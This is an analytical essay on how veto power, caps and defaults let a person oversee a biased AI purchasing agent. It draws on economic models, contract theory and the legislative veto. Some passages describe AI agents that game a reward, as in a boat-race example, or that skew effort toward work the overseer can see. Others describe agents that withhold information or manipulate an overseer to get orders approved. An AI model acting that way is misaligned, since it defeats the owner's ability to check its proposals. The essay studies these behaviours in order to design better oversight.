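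It is hard to say which norm would govern bargaining between a person and an AI agent. A president and a legislature have a history of dealing with each other, but the owner may not know how her agent responds to refusals. She can't assume that its second offer is a concession, because in a leapfrog the second offer asks for more than the first.

Delay also affects the two sides differently when the proposer is an AI agent, whereas Ali and colleagues assume that both lose from it at the same rate. The agent can send its next order almost immediately, so neither side loses much flour by waiting, but the owner has to give her attention to each new order. If she gets tired of refusing, she may accept a large order that she could have bargained down. The supplier could also program the agent never to propose fewer than 20 sacks. An owner who knew this would gain nothing by holding out for less,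 and the agent would have the ability to commit that Ali and colleagues assume a proposer lacks.

### Less initiative and more visible work

An agent has to find good options before it can propose them, and the prospect of being overruled may make the search less worthwhile. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a boss and a subordinate who can each investigate a set of possible projects. The subordinate chooses an effort e, which is also his probability of finding out what the projects are worth. The boss finds out with probability E, and then she carries out her own favorite. Otherwise she approves what he suggests. If his favorite project is worth b to him and effort costs him g(e), he works until

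(1 − E)b = g′(e).

The left side is what he expects to gain from a little more effort, and the right side is what that effort costs him. For example, if b is 0.8 and effort costs e²/2, he chooses an effort of 0.8 when the boss never investigates. When she finds out half the time, he chooses 0.4, because half of what he discovers won't help him.

However, the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model has more than a veto, because she can replace the subordinate's project with her own. In the basic model, each side's favorite project is worth something to the other. A boss who could only approve or reject would therefore approve the subordinate's favorite even after studying it, because rejecting it would leave her with no project. Her veto would then not discourage his initiative. It could if he expected some of his favorites to be worse for her than no project, but even then he could look for a second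 choice she would accept. So the loss of initiative is probably smaller under a bare veto than under the boss's full authority.

The loss of initiative also depends on the kind of work. Aghion and Tirole note that closer checking makes people behave better when everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement. A bakery owner who checks for orders above $500 loses little of the agent's initiative, but may lose more if she wants the agent to find unusual suppliers.

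Aghion and Tirole also consider a boss who lets a project start and can stop it later at a cost. She steps in only if the project is bad enough to justify that cost, so the subordinate keeps more initiative than if he had needed approval first, though less than if nobody could stop him. The bakery owner's right to cancel an order might work like this if the mill charged a $40 cancellation fee, because she would cancel only an order that would cost her more than $40 to keep.

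When an overseer has only a veto and can't see all of the agent's work, the agent may also put too much of its effort into the part the overseer sees. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) studies courts and government reviewers that can block an agency's regulations but can't write their own. A court can see whether an agency held hearings and compiled a thorough record, but it may be unable to judge the science, so it has to estimate a regulation's quality from the visible effort. An agency that wants approval therefore spends more effort on hearings and the record, and less on the science.

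In the bakery, the visible work might be a price comparison attached to each order, and the hidden work might be checking whether the mills deliver on time. Suppose that the quality of an order is 2√v + 2√h, where v is visible effort and h is hidden effort, and that effort costs the agent (v + h)²/4. These formulas fit Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's assumptions and give the following results:

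| | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Quality | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent needs no approval | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| The owner approves only if she expects quality of at least 4.4 | 2.1 | 0.56 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Same total effort, split evenly | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

The veto improves the order because the agent works harder overall. But it also wastes effort, since the same amount of work split evenly between visible and hidden work would have produced a better order. The owner can't get the better order by insisting on more hidden work, because she can't see whether the agent has done it.

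The agent may never propose some good orders. Its payoff is quality minus cost, which comes to 3 if it needs no approval and about 2.6 if it has to satisfy her. If the default is worth 2.8 to the agent, it will propose nothing. An order of quality 4.4 with its effort evenly split would have given the agent about 2.9 and left both sides at least as well off as the default.

Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson show that the overseer cannot credibly threaten to refuse all but very well-researched orders, because once an order is in front of her, she will approve anything she expects to be better than the default. They also find that the agent has no reason to hide its work, since it too wants quality and would rather put its effort where it does the most good. Forcing the agent to disclose more therefore achieves little, but making disclosure easier or helping the overseer understand what she sees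 can improve the result. For AI agents, this holds only if the agent shares the overseer's interest in quality.

### Does an AI agent bear a cost of effort?

Romer and Rosenthal's setter changes its proposal even if it doesn't mind effort, as long as it prefers the new proposal to the default. The same is true of the agents that offer menus, and repeated bargaining requires only some loss from delay. But Aghion and Tirole's result disappears if the agent doesn't mind effort, because it then investigates as thoroughly as it can whenever its project has any chance of going ahead. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's result also requires an agent that would rather avoid effort.

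Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson allow the cost of effort to be an opportunity cost, meaning that effort spent on one task is not available for another. An AI agent doesn't get tired, but it faces this kind of cost if its computing time is limited. If its developers trained it to finish tasks quickly and with few resources, it may also act as if effort itself were undesirable. An agent with no such training and plenty of computing time might lose no initiative at all under a veto.

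A hard limit on effort could make the shift toward visible work more harmful. Suppose the bakery's agent has two units of effort for each order. Left alone, it spends one on the price comparison and one on checking the mills, and quality is 4. If the owner insists on a comparison that takes 1.5 units, only 0.5 is left for the mills, and quality falls to about 3.9. In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, the veto improves quality because the agent can increase its total effort, which the bakery's agent can't do. An owner who understood this would accept the shorter comparison, but one who judged orders by how thorough they looked would insist on the longer one and get worse flour deliveries.

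## Veto, instruction and advance limits when the agent knows more

The agenda-setter model assumes that the owner knows how much flour she wants. Often she doesn't, because only the agent has gone through the café bookings, the weather forecast and last year's sales. If the agent also tends to order too much, she needs a way to use its knowledge without accepting all of its bias.

Economists compare vetoes, instructions and advance limits in one small model. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) takes it from a 1982 paper by Crawford and Sobel. Suppose the bakery needs between 0 and 100 sacks next week, and every amount is equally likely. The need is a number ω from 0 to 1, so 0.37 means 37 sacks, and only the agent sees it. The owner wants an order of exactly ω. The agent wants ω + b, where b is its bias, and the owner knows b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the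 order and what that side wanted, so an order that is ten sacks off gives the owner a loss of 0.01.

### Instructing, listening, letting go and setting a cap

If the owner gives an instruction without knowing what the agent knows, her best choice is 50 sacks every week. Her average loss is then the variance of ω, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

She could also ask the agent before deciding. Economists call this cheap talk, because the agent can say anything without penalty and its message binds nobody. Suppose the bias is 0.1. If the agent named the amount it wanted, she would take off ten sacks. The agent would then add ten to its request, she would take off twenty, and soon she could learn nothing from an exact figure.

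A rough message can still be truthful, though. The agent says "low" if the need is below 30 sacks and "high" if it is above, and she orders 15 or 65, the average need in each case. When the need is exactly 30, the agent wants 40, which is 25 sacks from either order, so it has no reason to lie when the need is above or below 30. Her loss is 0.3³/12 + 0.7³/12, or about 0.031.

If she gives the agent free rein, she gets ten sacks too many every week, and her loss is b² = 0.010, a third of her loss after hearing its advice. In general, her loss under cheap talk with n different messages is 1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3, which is more than b² whenever n is at least two. So in this model, whenever the agent's advice is informative, she does better by giving the agent free rein.

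She can do slightly better by letting the agent choose but capping its orders in advance. Economists call it constrained delegation when an agent chooses freely from a set that somebody else has fixed. A cap only matters in weeks when the agent would have gone above it. She gets the same amount in all of those weeks, so the cap should equal her average need in them. A cap of 1 − b does this. The agent reaches it when ω + b = 1 − b, which means ω = 1 − 2b, and the average need between 1 − 2b and 1 is 1 − b. (Mylovanov's text gives the cut-off as 1 − b, apparently a slip.)

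With a bias of 0.1 the cap is 90 sacks, and it binds once the need reaches 80. Her loss is

0.8 × 0.1² + (0.1³ + 0.1³)/3 ≈ 0.0087.

The first term covers the weeks below the cap, when she gets ten sacks too many. The second covers the weeks at the cap, when the order ranges from ten sacks too many to ten too few.

Banning amounts in the middle would not help her. If she forbade orders between 40 and 60 sacks, an agent that wanted 45 would order 40, and one that wanted 55 would order 60. The average order would stay the same, but her average loss in those weeks would rise from 0.010 to about 0.013 because the error would now vary. Ball and Gao (2024) describe an exception. When an agent has to be induced to gather information, a gap can help by making it less attractive to stay uninformed.

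The ranking changes when the bias is 0.4:

| The owner's average loss | Bias of 0.1 | Bias of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction without the agent's knowledge | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Instruction after hearing its advice | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Free rein | 0.010 | 0.160 |
| Cap at 1 − b | 0.0087 | 0.075 |

An agent with a bias of 0.4 can't tell her anything she would believe, because even two distinct messages are credible only when the bias is below 0.25. Free rein is worse than a blind instruction at this bias, because ordering 40 sacks too many every week does more harm than guessing. The two are equally good at a bias of about 0.29. A cap of 60 sacks still beats both. Under that cap, the agent orders the amount it prefers only when the need is below 20 sacks, and otherwise orders 60. Once the bias reaches 0.5, the best cap is 50 sacks and the agent always orders 50, just as it would under the blind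 instruction.

Free rein and the cap both depend on the owner keeping a promise. When the agent orders 40 sacks and its bias is 0.1, she can work out that she needs 30. She would like to change the order, but if she made a habit of it, the agent would inflate its orders and the two would be back to cheap talk. An advance limit therefore includes a commitment not to overrule any order within it.

### A veto with a default that someone else fixed

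Now suppose the owner has only a veto and no cap. Assume at first that someone else has set the default, a standing order for 50 sacks that goes out whenever she uses her veto. The bias is 0.1.

If the agent kept asking for ten sacks more than the bakery needed, a proposal of 60 would tell her that she needed 50, and she would refuse it to get exactly that. In fact she would refuse every proposal between 50 and 70, because the default would be closer to her need. An agent that expects this will change its proposals. In the equilibrium that gives her the most information, the results are:

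| Sacks needed | Sacks delivered |
|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | Ten more than needed |
| 40 to 50 | 50, the default |
| 50 to 70 | 70 |
| 70 to 80 | 90 |
| 80 to 100 | Ten more than needed |

When the need is exactly 50, the agent wants 60 and finds 50 and 70 equally good, so it switches from 50 to 70 as the need rises past that point. When the owner sees a proposal of 70, she knows only that she needs between 50 and 70. The average is 60, which is equally far from 70 and the default of 50, so she approves.

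She still gets ten sacks too many on average, the same as when the agent has free rein. But the surplus now varies from zero to twenty sacks, and because her loss grows with the square of the surplus, this variation raises it from 0.010 to about 0.0113. She would have been better off without the veto, even though using it or threatening to use it is sensible each time.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that keeping a veto typically lowers the principal's payoff unless the conflict of interest is extreme. In Mylovanov's restatement of the result for this model, free rein is better whenever the bias b is no more than (1 − p₀)/3, where p₀ is the default. With a default of 50 sacks, that limit is about 0.17. Above it, a veto is better if the principal is not too risk-averse.

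A bias of 0.4 is well beyond that point. In one equilibrium, the agent proposes what it wants if the bakery needs fewer than ten sacks and otherwise leaves the standing order in place. The owner loses about 0.079, half of what she would lose by giving the agent free rein and slightly less than she would lose by giving a blind instruction.

Dessein could only compare free rein with the most informative veto equilibrium then known, so a more informative one might have existed. Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, found all the equilibria and proved that none is more informative than the one Dessein used. They also applied the model to a doctor who earns more from heavier treatment and a patient who can refuse treatment but can't prescribe his own. The doctor distorts the diagnosis to avoid a refusal, and the patient can lose more from the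 distorted diagnosis than from the extra treatment. An empirical study that only counted treatments would miss the harm from the distorted diagnosis.

Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, came to the opposite conclusion from Dessein. In his model, a veto beats free rein at any feasible level of conflict if the veto makes the agent drop low-quality proposals it would otherwise have carried out and such proposals are likely enough.

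Something similar can happen in the bakery. When the need is between 40 and 50 sacks, an agent with free rein orders between 50 and 60, which is worse for the owner than the standing order. Her veto prevents those orders. In the uniform model, only one week in ten is like this, too few to offset the information she loses elsewhere. If more than one week in four were like this, with all other needs still equally likely, she would do better with a veto than with free rein, given the same bias and default.

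Some economists had attributed the disagreement to the default, which is low in Marino's model and high in Dessein's. Lubensky and Schmidbauer conclude that the crucial difference is how likely the various states are. They can reverse Dessein's result by changing those probabilities while keeping his high default.

### Choosing the default

Dessein and Marino take the default as given. Mylovanov lets the principal choose it, and a veto can then do everything a cap can.

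Let the bias be 0.1 again, and let the owner set up a standing order for 90 sacks that goes out whenever she refuses a proposal. The agent proposes the amount it wants if that is below 90, and otherwise proposes 90. She approves anything up to 90 and refuses anything above it. Neither side has a reason to depart from this:

- A proposal below 90, say 60, tells her that she needs 50. Approving leaves her ten sacks over and refusing leaves her 40 over, so she approves. The same holds for every proposal below 90, because the default is always further above her need than the proposal is.
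- If the agent proposes 90, approval and refusal give her the same order.
- A proposal above 90, say 95, should never arrive. If one does, she has to guess what it means. She might reasonably conclude that the need is somewhere between 80 and 100, as it is when the agent proposes 90. The average is 90, so she prefers the default and refuses.
- The agent can get any amount up to 90 and nothing above it. It faces the same choice as under a cap of 90, so it makes the same orders.

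Her loss is about 0.0087, the same as with the cap, although she has not promised which orders she will approve. She judges each one on its merits when it reaches her phone.

The default has to be set at the right level. If it were 80 sacks, she would be tempted to refuse a proposal of 85, because she could infer from it that she needs 75. If the default were 95, an agent that wanted 100 would get 95 by making a proposal she was sure to refuse. That is less harmful, since it raises the cap by only five sacks, and her loss of about 0.0089 is still smaller than under free rein. Mylovanov shows that a default somewhat above 1 − b beats free rein however risk-averse the principal is.

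His general result, which he calls the veto-power principle, is that an overseer can use a veto with the right default to reproduce any outcome of an advance limit. When the agent's bias always points the same way, the right default is the most extreme decision in that direction that the limit would have allowed. This default is extreme enough that she never prefers it to an acceptable proposal, and the agent can't use it to get more than it would have gotten under the limit.

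On this reading, Dessein's and Marino's results are compatible. In the bakery, with the same agent and the same bias, a veto is worse than free rein when the default is 50 sacks and better when it is 90. When the default is fixed, whether a veto is better depends on where the default lies and which weeks are common. An overseer who can choose the default can avoid a bad one, and under Mylovanov's conditions her veto can do at least as well as any other arrangement.

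But the owner makes her most important decision before the agent starts work, when she sets up the standing order. After that, she never refuses a proposal that the agent has reason to make. This default acts as part of the agent's mandate, and the agent has to take it into account because she can veto its proposals.

A cap and a veto that would produce the same result if the agent followed the rules can still differ when it breaks them. Mylovanov mentions *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), in which a member of the society issued an unofficial opinion that a company's product was unsafe, and a competitor used it to drive the company out of business. The US Supreme Court held the society liable because the member had appeared to speak for it. Afterwards the society required someone who had not worked on an opinion to approve it before release. If the bakery's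 agent ignores a cap and orders 200 sacks, the owner may similarly owe the mill for them. She avoids that problem if orders can't go out without her approval.

### What the owner has to know and be unable to do

To set the default at 1 − b, the owner needs to know b. Suppose she thinks the bias is 0.1 and sets the default at 90 sacks, but the bias is really 0.4. She will approve orders that are 40 sacks too large, believing they are only 10 too large, and lose about 0.10, more than if she had ordered 50 sacks blindly. If she makes the opposite mistake and sets the default at 60 when the bias is 0.1, she loses about 0.027, nearly three times her loss under free rein. An advance cap is vulnerable to the same errors, so they are no reason to prefer either a veto or a cap.

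She might estimate an AI agent's bias by running it on past weeks for which she knows the right answer. This is easier with software than with a human buyer, who would notice the test and could not repeat the same week twenty times. But the estimate is valid only if the supplier does not change the system and the agent behaves the same way in the test as it does at work.

The result also has a stranger requirement, which is that refusing a proposal must make 90 sacks of flour arrive. Almost nobody would build purchasing software that way. With the bakery's usual default of no order and a bias of 0.1, the owner does slightly worse than under free rein, even in a favorable equilibrium. The agent asks for ten sacks when she needs fewer than ten, and for 30 when she needs between ten and 20. When she needs more than 20, it proposes the amount it wants. Her expected loss across all these cases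 is about 0.0107.

In the agenda-setter model, the owner knew her own ideal, and the best default was that ideal. When she doesn't know it, with a moderate default she is tempted to refuse proposals she should approve, and the agent responds by hiding what it knows. Mylovanov finds that the best default becomes more extreme as the agent's bias shrinks, so the default should be close to the maximum when the agent nearly shares her aims.

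For most AI agents, a refusal means that nothing happens. That is the wrong default for an agent that tends to spend, send or change too much, but it suits one that tends to do too little. If the bakery's agent were biased toward ordering ten sacks fewer than the bakery needed, the best default would be an order of ten sacks, which is close to no order.

The owner must also be unable to replace the agent's decision with her own. Suppose besides the standing order for 90 sacks, she has a button that orders 50. She would press it whenever the agent proposed between 50 and 70, because 50 would be closer to her need. The agent would expect this and stop making honest proposals in that range. Mylovanov proves that an overseer can get the best outcome only if, apart from the extreme default, she can't impose any of the decisions she wants the agent to make. If she could order any amount after hearing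 the proposal, the arrangement would become cheap talk again, and her loss would rise from 0.0087 to 0.031.

A pure veto meets this condition, which is a surprising advantage. An overseer who can also amend proposals or telephone the mill would have to restrain herself, although a lack of time or expertise may stop her from using those powers.

For AI agents, however, the argument depends on whether the agent adapts its proposals to how she uses them. If it always asks for ten sacks more than the bakery needs, however she responds, then the power to amend is the best one she could have, because she can take ten sacks off every order and lose nothing. The theory's argument against amending applies to an agent that works out, or learns from experience, that she is discounting its figures. Someone would have to test a particular system to find out which kind it is.

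Even with the right default, the good outcome is only one of several equilibria. In the worst, the owner takes every proposal to mean that she needs 90 sacks. She refuses anything less, the agent has no reason to propose anything informative, and 90 sacks arrive every week. Her loss is about 0.24, nearly three times her loss under a blind instruction. A cap avoids this because the agent's choice takes effect however she interprets it.

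Lubensky and Schmidbauer give some reason for optimism by showing that, in the uniform model with squared losses, Mylovanov's equilibrium is the most informative and both sides prefer it to the others. Mylovanov adds that people can agree on what to expect, as when NASA and Congress put in writing how the agency would carry out the law that funded it. But Lubensky and Schmidbauer also cite an experiment by Battaglini and colleagues, with several advisers and a veto, that gives some support to a simpler, less informative kind of equilibrium. An owner who has never thought about what a proposal of 60 sacks reveals may well end up in that kind.

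Mylovanov's principle also doesn't cover an agent that plays safe, ordering too much in slow weeks and too little in busy ones. It covers agents whose bias always points the same way, and those that exaggerate by doing the reverse. He gives the example of an agent that wants ω/2 + 1/4 and may choose anything from 1/3 to 2/3, and writes that no default can reproduce the result. This is slightly too strong, because a default of exactly 50 sacks works. The agent's proposal then always lies between the default and the owner's need, so she approves it. Any other default fails. If it were 60, for example, she would refuse an order of 57 sacks, because she could infer from it that she needs 64, which is closer to 60.

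An owner who decides each veto case by case also can't generally reproduce rules that leave the decision partly to chance. Once she has learned what she needs from a proposal, she will want the better option for certain rather than a random choice. This limitation matters most when the agent wants the same thing whatever the facts are.

### An agent that always wants more

So far the agent has wanted more flour in weeks when the bakery needed more. But a purchasing agent that its supplier had trained to maximize sales might want the largest possible order every week. It would always order up to the cap, so the owner would learn nothing about her needs from its orders. The best cap would be 50 sacks, with the same loss of 0.083 as a blind instruction.

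*The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (Hu and Lei, 2025) shows that an overseer can still use a veto to get information from such an agent if she commits in advance to how often she will use it. In its example, a policy maker has a biased adviser. A mild policy is right in half of all cases and an aggressive one in the other half, and only the adviser knows which case it is. The right policy is worth 1 to the policy maker, the wrong one is worth −3, and doing nothing is worth 0. The adviser gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild one and 0 from doing nothing, whichever policy is right.

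Without the adviser's information, she would do nothing. Suppose she promises to approve every mild proposal and to veto half of the aggressive ones at random. The adviser now expects a payoff of 1 from either proposal, so he loses nothing by telling the truth. If he does, she gets 1 in the mild cases and an average of 1/2 in the aggressive ones, or 3/4 overall. No other rule that keeps the adviser honest gives her a higher average payoff.

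The promise is essential because if the adviser made aggressive proposals only when they were right, she would want to approve them all, and he would then never propose anything else. When she decides case by case, in one equilibrium he also proposes the aggressive policy in a third of the cases that call for the mild one. She is then indifferent between approving and vetoing it, so she is willing to veto half the time, but her average payoff is only 1/3.

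Hu and Lei prove that the best rule for agents of this kind is always a veto rule if the overseer is more risk-averse than the agent about the non-default options. If the agent is equally happy with 60 sacks for certain and a coin toss between 40 and 80, a more risk-averse owner prefers the certain 60. So if a rule picks at random among several orders, she can replace them with a single order that suits the agent just as well and her better. The only randomness left in the rule is whether she approves or vetoes that order.

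To apply their formula to the bakery, suppose the agent cares only about the expected number of sacks and gets none if the owner refuses. After a refusal, she buys flour at a supermarket, at an extra cost equivalent to a loss of 0.083 however much she needs. She then approves every order of up to about 30 sacks and vetoes larger orders more often the larger they are. If she needs 50 sacks, the agent proposes 41, and she refuses about a quarter of the time. If she needs 100, it proposes 96, and she refuses about two times in three. The agent can expect 30 sacks in every case, so it has no reason to misreport. Her loss is about 0.035, less than half the loss from a blind instruction.

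When the risk condition fails, a veto may not be the best tool. In Hu and Lei's counterexample, the overseer's loss is proportional to the error, while the agent's loss is the square of its distance from the maximum, so the agent is more averse to risk than she is. She can then get as close as she likes to the ideal result, without ever using the default, by picking amounts at random. Their average is just below what she needs, and they vary enough to make the agent indifferent between telling the truth and lying.

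A person would find the bakery rule hard to keep, because she would have to turn down a 96-sack order two times in three while believing she needed 100. Approval software could draw the random number for her, so this kind of commitment may be easier with an AI agent than with a human adviser. But the refusals would then come from a rule she fixed before the agent started work, and the agent would have to have the odds and take them into account when choosing what to propose.

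## When the mandate cannot be fully written in advance

With the right default, a veto can reproduce an advance limit, but the models behind that result assume a complete list of what might happen. In the bakery example, all that matters about the week is how many sacks of flour the bakery needs, from 0 to 100. Nobody who sets up a real purchasing agent has such a list. Suppose the supplier gives the agent the mandate "keep the bakery in stock as cheaply as possible, and never spend over $500 in a week". That mandate doesn't cover what to do if a mill recalls a batch of flour, a school asks for bread without nuts, or a cheap new mill turns out to belong to a rival bakery that would like to know how much flour the owner buys.

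A veto looks like a natural remedy because the owner can decide a case when it comes up. Even if she didn't think of rival bakeries in advance, she can refuse the order when she sees it.

### Why mandates have gaps

For economists and lawyers, a complete contract specifies what the agent gets for every action in every state of the world. People almost never manage to write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. It looks complete, but the two sides probably don't mean it to apply if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

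They argue that an AI agent's objective has the same kind of gaps. Designers often train an agent with a reward function, a formula that assigns a value to each action in each situation. Unlike a contract, which may not cover a case, a reward function assigns a value even in situations the designer never considered, and that value may be badly wrong. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score well by circling the targets without finishing the race.

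Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield trace the gaps in contracts and in objectives to similar causes:

| Cause | In a contract | In an AI agent's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every case | The parties forget the hurricane | The designers overlook a side effect |
| More detail costs too much | Drafting takes time and lawyers | Design and engineering take time |
| Some things can't be put into usable terms | A court can't observe or verify them | No known technique can teach them to the agent |
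| People expect to know more later | The parties plan to renegotiate, or leave the point to a court | The designers plan to revise the objective, or leave the point to a third party |

They call errors of this kind "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", which is weaker than saying that every objective has them. The objective of winning at chess may have no gaps. But it's hard to think of a complete mandate for an agent that buys things. Even "order 50 kg of rye every Monday" is incomplete, because the owner doesn't want rye when the bakery is closed for August.

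A longer mandate isn't always better, either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an economic result about jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, the teachers will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, the supplier might add "pay the lowest price per sack" to the agent's mandate because prices are easy to measure, and the agent might then neglect on-time delivery. Leaving prices out of the mandate could serve the bakery better, but then somebody would have to judge whether a particular price was too high.

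One standard result in economics is that the right to make decisions a contract leaves open should go to the side whose decisions do more to determine the joint profit. If the agent's decisions matter more, the best arrangement may be to sell it the firm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the equivalent for software is to reward it for the success of the whole enterprise as well as its own task. The bakery's agent might then count customer complaints and lost sales as well as the flour bill. That would cover some of what the mandate omits, but whoever chose the measures could still leave something out.

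### Can a veto fill them?

A veto divides the decisions that the mandate leaves open. The agent proposes what to do, and the owner decides whether it may happen. The argument that this fills the gaps runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can write down in advance what the agent should do in every situation.
2. The owner can recognize a bad order when she sees it, even if she could not have described it beforehand.
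3. Bad orders reach her before they do harm, with enough information to show what is wrong.
4. Refusing a bad order leaves her better off than approving it.
5. So an owner with a veto can leave gaps in the mandate and deal with them as they come up.

A case is often easier to judge than to foresee. If the phone shows an order for flour from a recalled batch, the owner knows at once that she doesn't want it. She may judge less well when the decision depends on something only the agent knows, such as how much flour the bakery needs. Whether a refusal leaves her better off depends on the default. If she will run out of flour by Friday, she may have to approve a bad order.

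The assumption that she will see what is wrong looks weakest for AI agents. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, with a reward for each box and no penalty for breaking things. One day a vase is in its path, and the robot knocks it over. If the robot had needed approval for each trip, the request would probably have read "carry box 12 to the far wall", and a person would have approved it. The reward function left out the vase, so there was no reason for the request to include it. Deciding what to display takes the same foresight as writing the mandate. The owner's phone shows the price, the quantity and the mill, but not who owns the mill, because nobody thought that would matter.

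The agent may also have a reason to leave things out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI system "weakly strategic" if its reward function differs from what people want, because it then pursues its own reward even at their expense. A "strongly strategic" system could also manipulate people or rewrite its own reward function. Drawing on Aghion and Tirole's model, they suggest that what a strongly strategic system tells a human may depend on what it believes she knows, though they consider this more speculative. If the bakery's agent were strongly strategic and predicted that the owner would refuse an order if she learned that a rival owned the mill, it would have a reason not to tell her.

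A human mover paid only by the box would still walk around a vase in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she knows people will blame her if she breaks one. She might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. Lawyers would say the contract has an implied term against breaking things. Courts and customs supply many such terms, and both sides know this when they make the agreement. These terms therefore fill most of the gaps in a human contract before anyone has to refuse anything.

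Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI will need similar outside help. They think building one community's norms into an agent is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want agents instead to work out which actions the people around them would condemn, because the answer changes with the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase. An agent that had learned from one refusal never to break a vase would get this case wrong.

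### Refusing without a standard

Even if the owner catches every bad order, the agent may not know what to propose instead. Suppose she refuses 200 kg of almond flour from a mill that the agent hasn't used before. She may object to the quantity, the price, the nuts or the mill. If the mandate doesn't define a bad order, the agent has to guess. It might propose 150 kg from the same mill when she objected to the mill, or stop proposing new mills when she objected to the nuts. A human buyer might not be told the reason either, but he would probably know about the school's request and could guess that the nuts were the problem.

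A stated standard helps the agent guess why the owner refused a purchase. If the mandate includes "buy nothing that would be unsafe for our customers", a refusal may show the agent how that standard applies to almond flour. OpenAI makes a similar comparison with government in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of how it writes rules for its models: a constitution can't anticipate every case, so governments also need rulings that interpret it. But a court usually gives reasons for its ruling, and the owner can only press one of two buttons on her phone. The agent still can't be sure that she refused the almond flour because of that standard, since she might just have thought it was expensive.

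The agent may not need a standard if the owner's refusals are consistent and it sees enough of them. But consistency is hard for someone who has never written down what she is looking for. She may refuse an order on Monday that she would have approved on Thursday, and without a standard neither she nor the agent can tell which decision was the mistake.

### Instructions beforehand and review afterward

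Governments have tried both stating what they want beforehand and reviewing decisions afterward. Elizabeth Magill, a scholar of administrative law, compared these methods in *The First Word* (2007), a paper on presidential signing statements. An American president issues a signing statement when signing a bill, and may use it to tell government agencies how he reads the new law or to say that he considers part of it unconstitutional. The agencies receive it before they start carrying out the law.

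A president who only reviews what an agency has done can't correct its failure to act. If the agency never writes a regulation, the White House has no draft to reject, much as the bakery owner can't refuse an order that the agent never proposes. The president can use instructions given beforehand to make the agency act, and also to influence the many small decisions that no one will ever send to the White House.

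But agencies don't necessarily follow such statements. Magill cites an audit of 19 provisions that a president had objected to in signing statements. Three had not been triggered. Of the other 16, agencies had implemented ten as Congress wrote them and had not done so with six.

These numbers don't show that the president's objections caused the six departures. Agencies sometimes fail to carry out provisions that no president has objected to, because they lack money, disagree with Congress or make mistakes. The president may also have objected to the very provisions that agencies would have resisted anyway. Isolating the effect would require a comparison with similar provisions that drew no objection, and the count of 19 doesn't include any. The ten also don't show that agencies ignored the president, since he might record an objection without wanting the agency to act differently.

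An instruction to an AI agent is easier to test than one to a government agency. A developer can run the same agent on the same task many times, with and without the instruction, and compare the results, which no one can do with a government agency.

### The legislative veto

Congress has had to write mandates for agencies whose work it could not foresee. For much of the twentieth century, it dealt with this partly through the legislative veto, a provision that let it block an agency's decision without passing a new law. Some versions required a vote of both houses, some required a vote of one house, and others let a single committee decide.

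Scholars usually date the legislative veto to 1932, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026). President Hoover wanted broad authority to reorganize the government, and in exchange he offered to let either house of Congress reject his plans. Congress gave him a wide mandate because it kept a veto, and it later made the same trade in many other fields. By the early 1980s, hundreds of statutes contained a legislative veto.

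The case that ended the legislative veto in law also shows how little an agent can learn from a veto. Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States on a student visa in 1966 and stayed after it expired. The law allowed officials to suspend a deportation if the person met certain criteria. An immigration judge found that Chadha met them, including good moral character and extreme hardship if deported. The House of Representatives then overturned the decision for him and five other people without debate or a recorded vote, which would have given officials very little guidance on how to avoid another veto.

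In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House could not exercise this veto alone. The veto changed the legal rights of a person outside Congress, and the Constitution requires such a change to pass both houses and go to the president. Justice Powell agreed with the result for a narrower reason. He thought Congress had decided the rights of particular people, as a court would, without the rules and procedures that bind a court.

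Justice White's dissent made an argument much like the case for filling gaps with a veto. Without the veto, he wrote, Congress had to either try to write laws specific enough to cover endless special circumstances, which he called a hopeless task, or hand its lawmaking over to the agencies. His argument explains why Congress wanted the veto, but it doesn't show that the veto improved the agencies' decisions.

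In *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court struck down Congress's veto but left officials' power to suspend deportations in place. Justice Rehnquist objected that Congress would not have wanted officials to have that power without the veto. But courts have treated most other legislative vetoes the same way, so agencies kept broad mandates that Congress had granted on the understanding that it could block their use.

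The bakery owner, too, may accept a loose mandate because she can refuse bad orders. If the approval screen later breaks and the software sends orders anyway, she loses her veto but the mandate stays loose. The Congressional Research Service suggests that legislators could avoid this by providing that the delegated power ends if a court strikes down the veto. Similarly, the software could block the agent from buying whenever the owner can't refuse an order. The shelves might then go empty, but if the agent kept buying, a $500 spending limit would be a poor substitute for her judgment about the rival's mill.

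### What survived informally

Congress kept enacting legislative vetoes after 1983, nearly 1,000 of them by the end of 2013, according to a survey that the Congressional Research Service cites. Courts would not enforce them, but agencies may comply anyway. An agency that needs money from a committee next year has a reason to get the committee's approval this year.

That reason may not apply to an AI agent. It depends on the agency lasting from year to year, caring about its budget and knowing that the committee will remember. The bakery's software has no budget to lose, but its supplier wants to keep the owner as a customer, so her refusals might influence the supplier even if they don't influence the agent.

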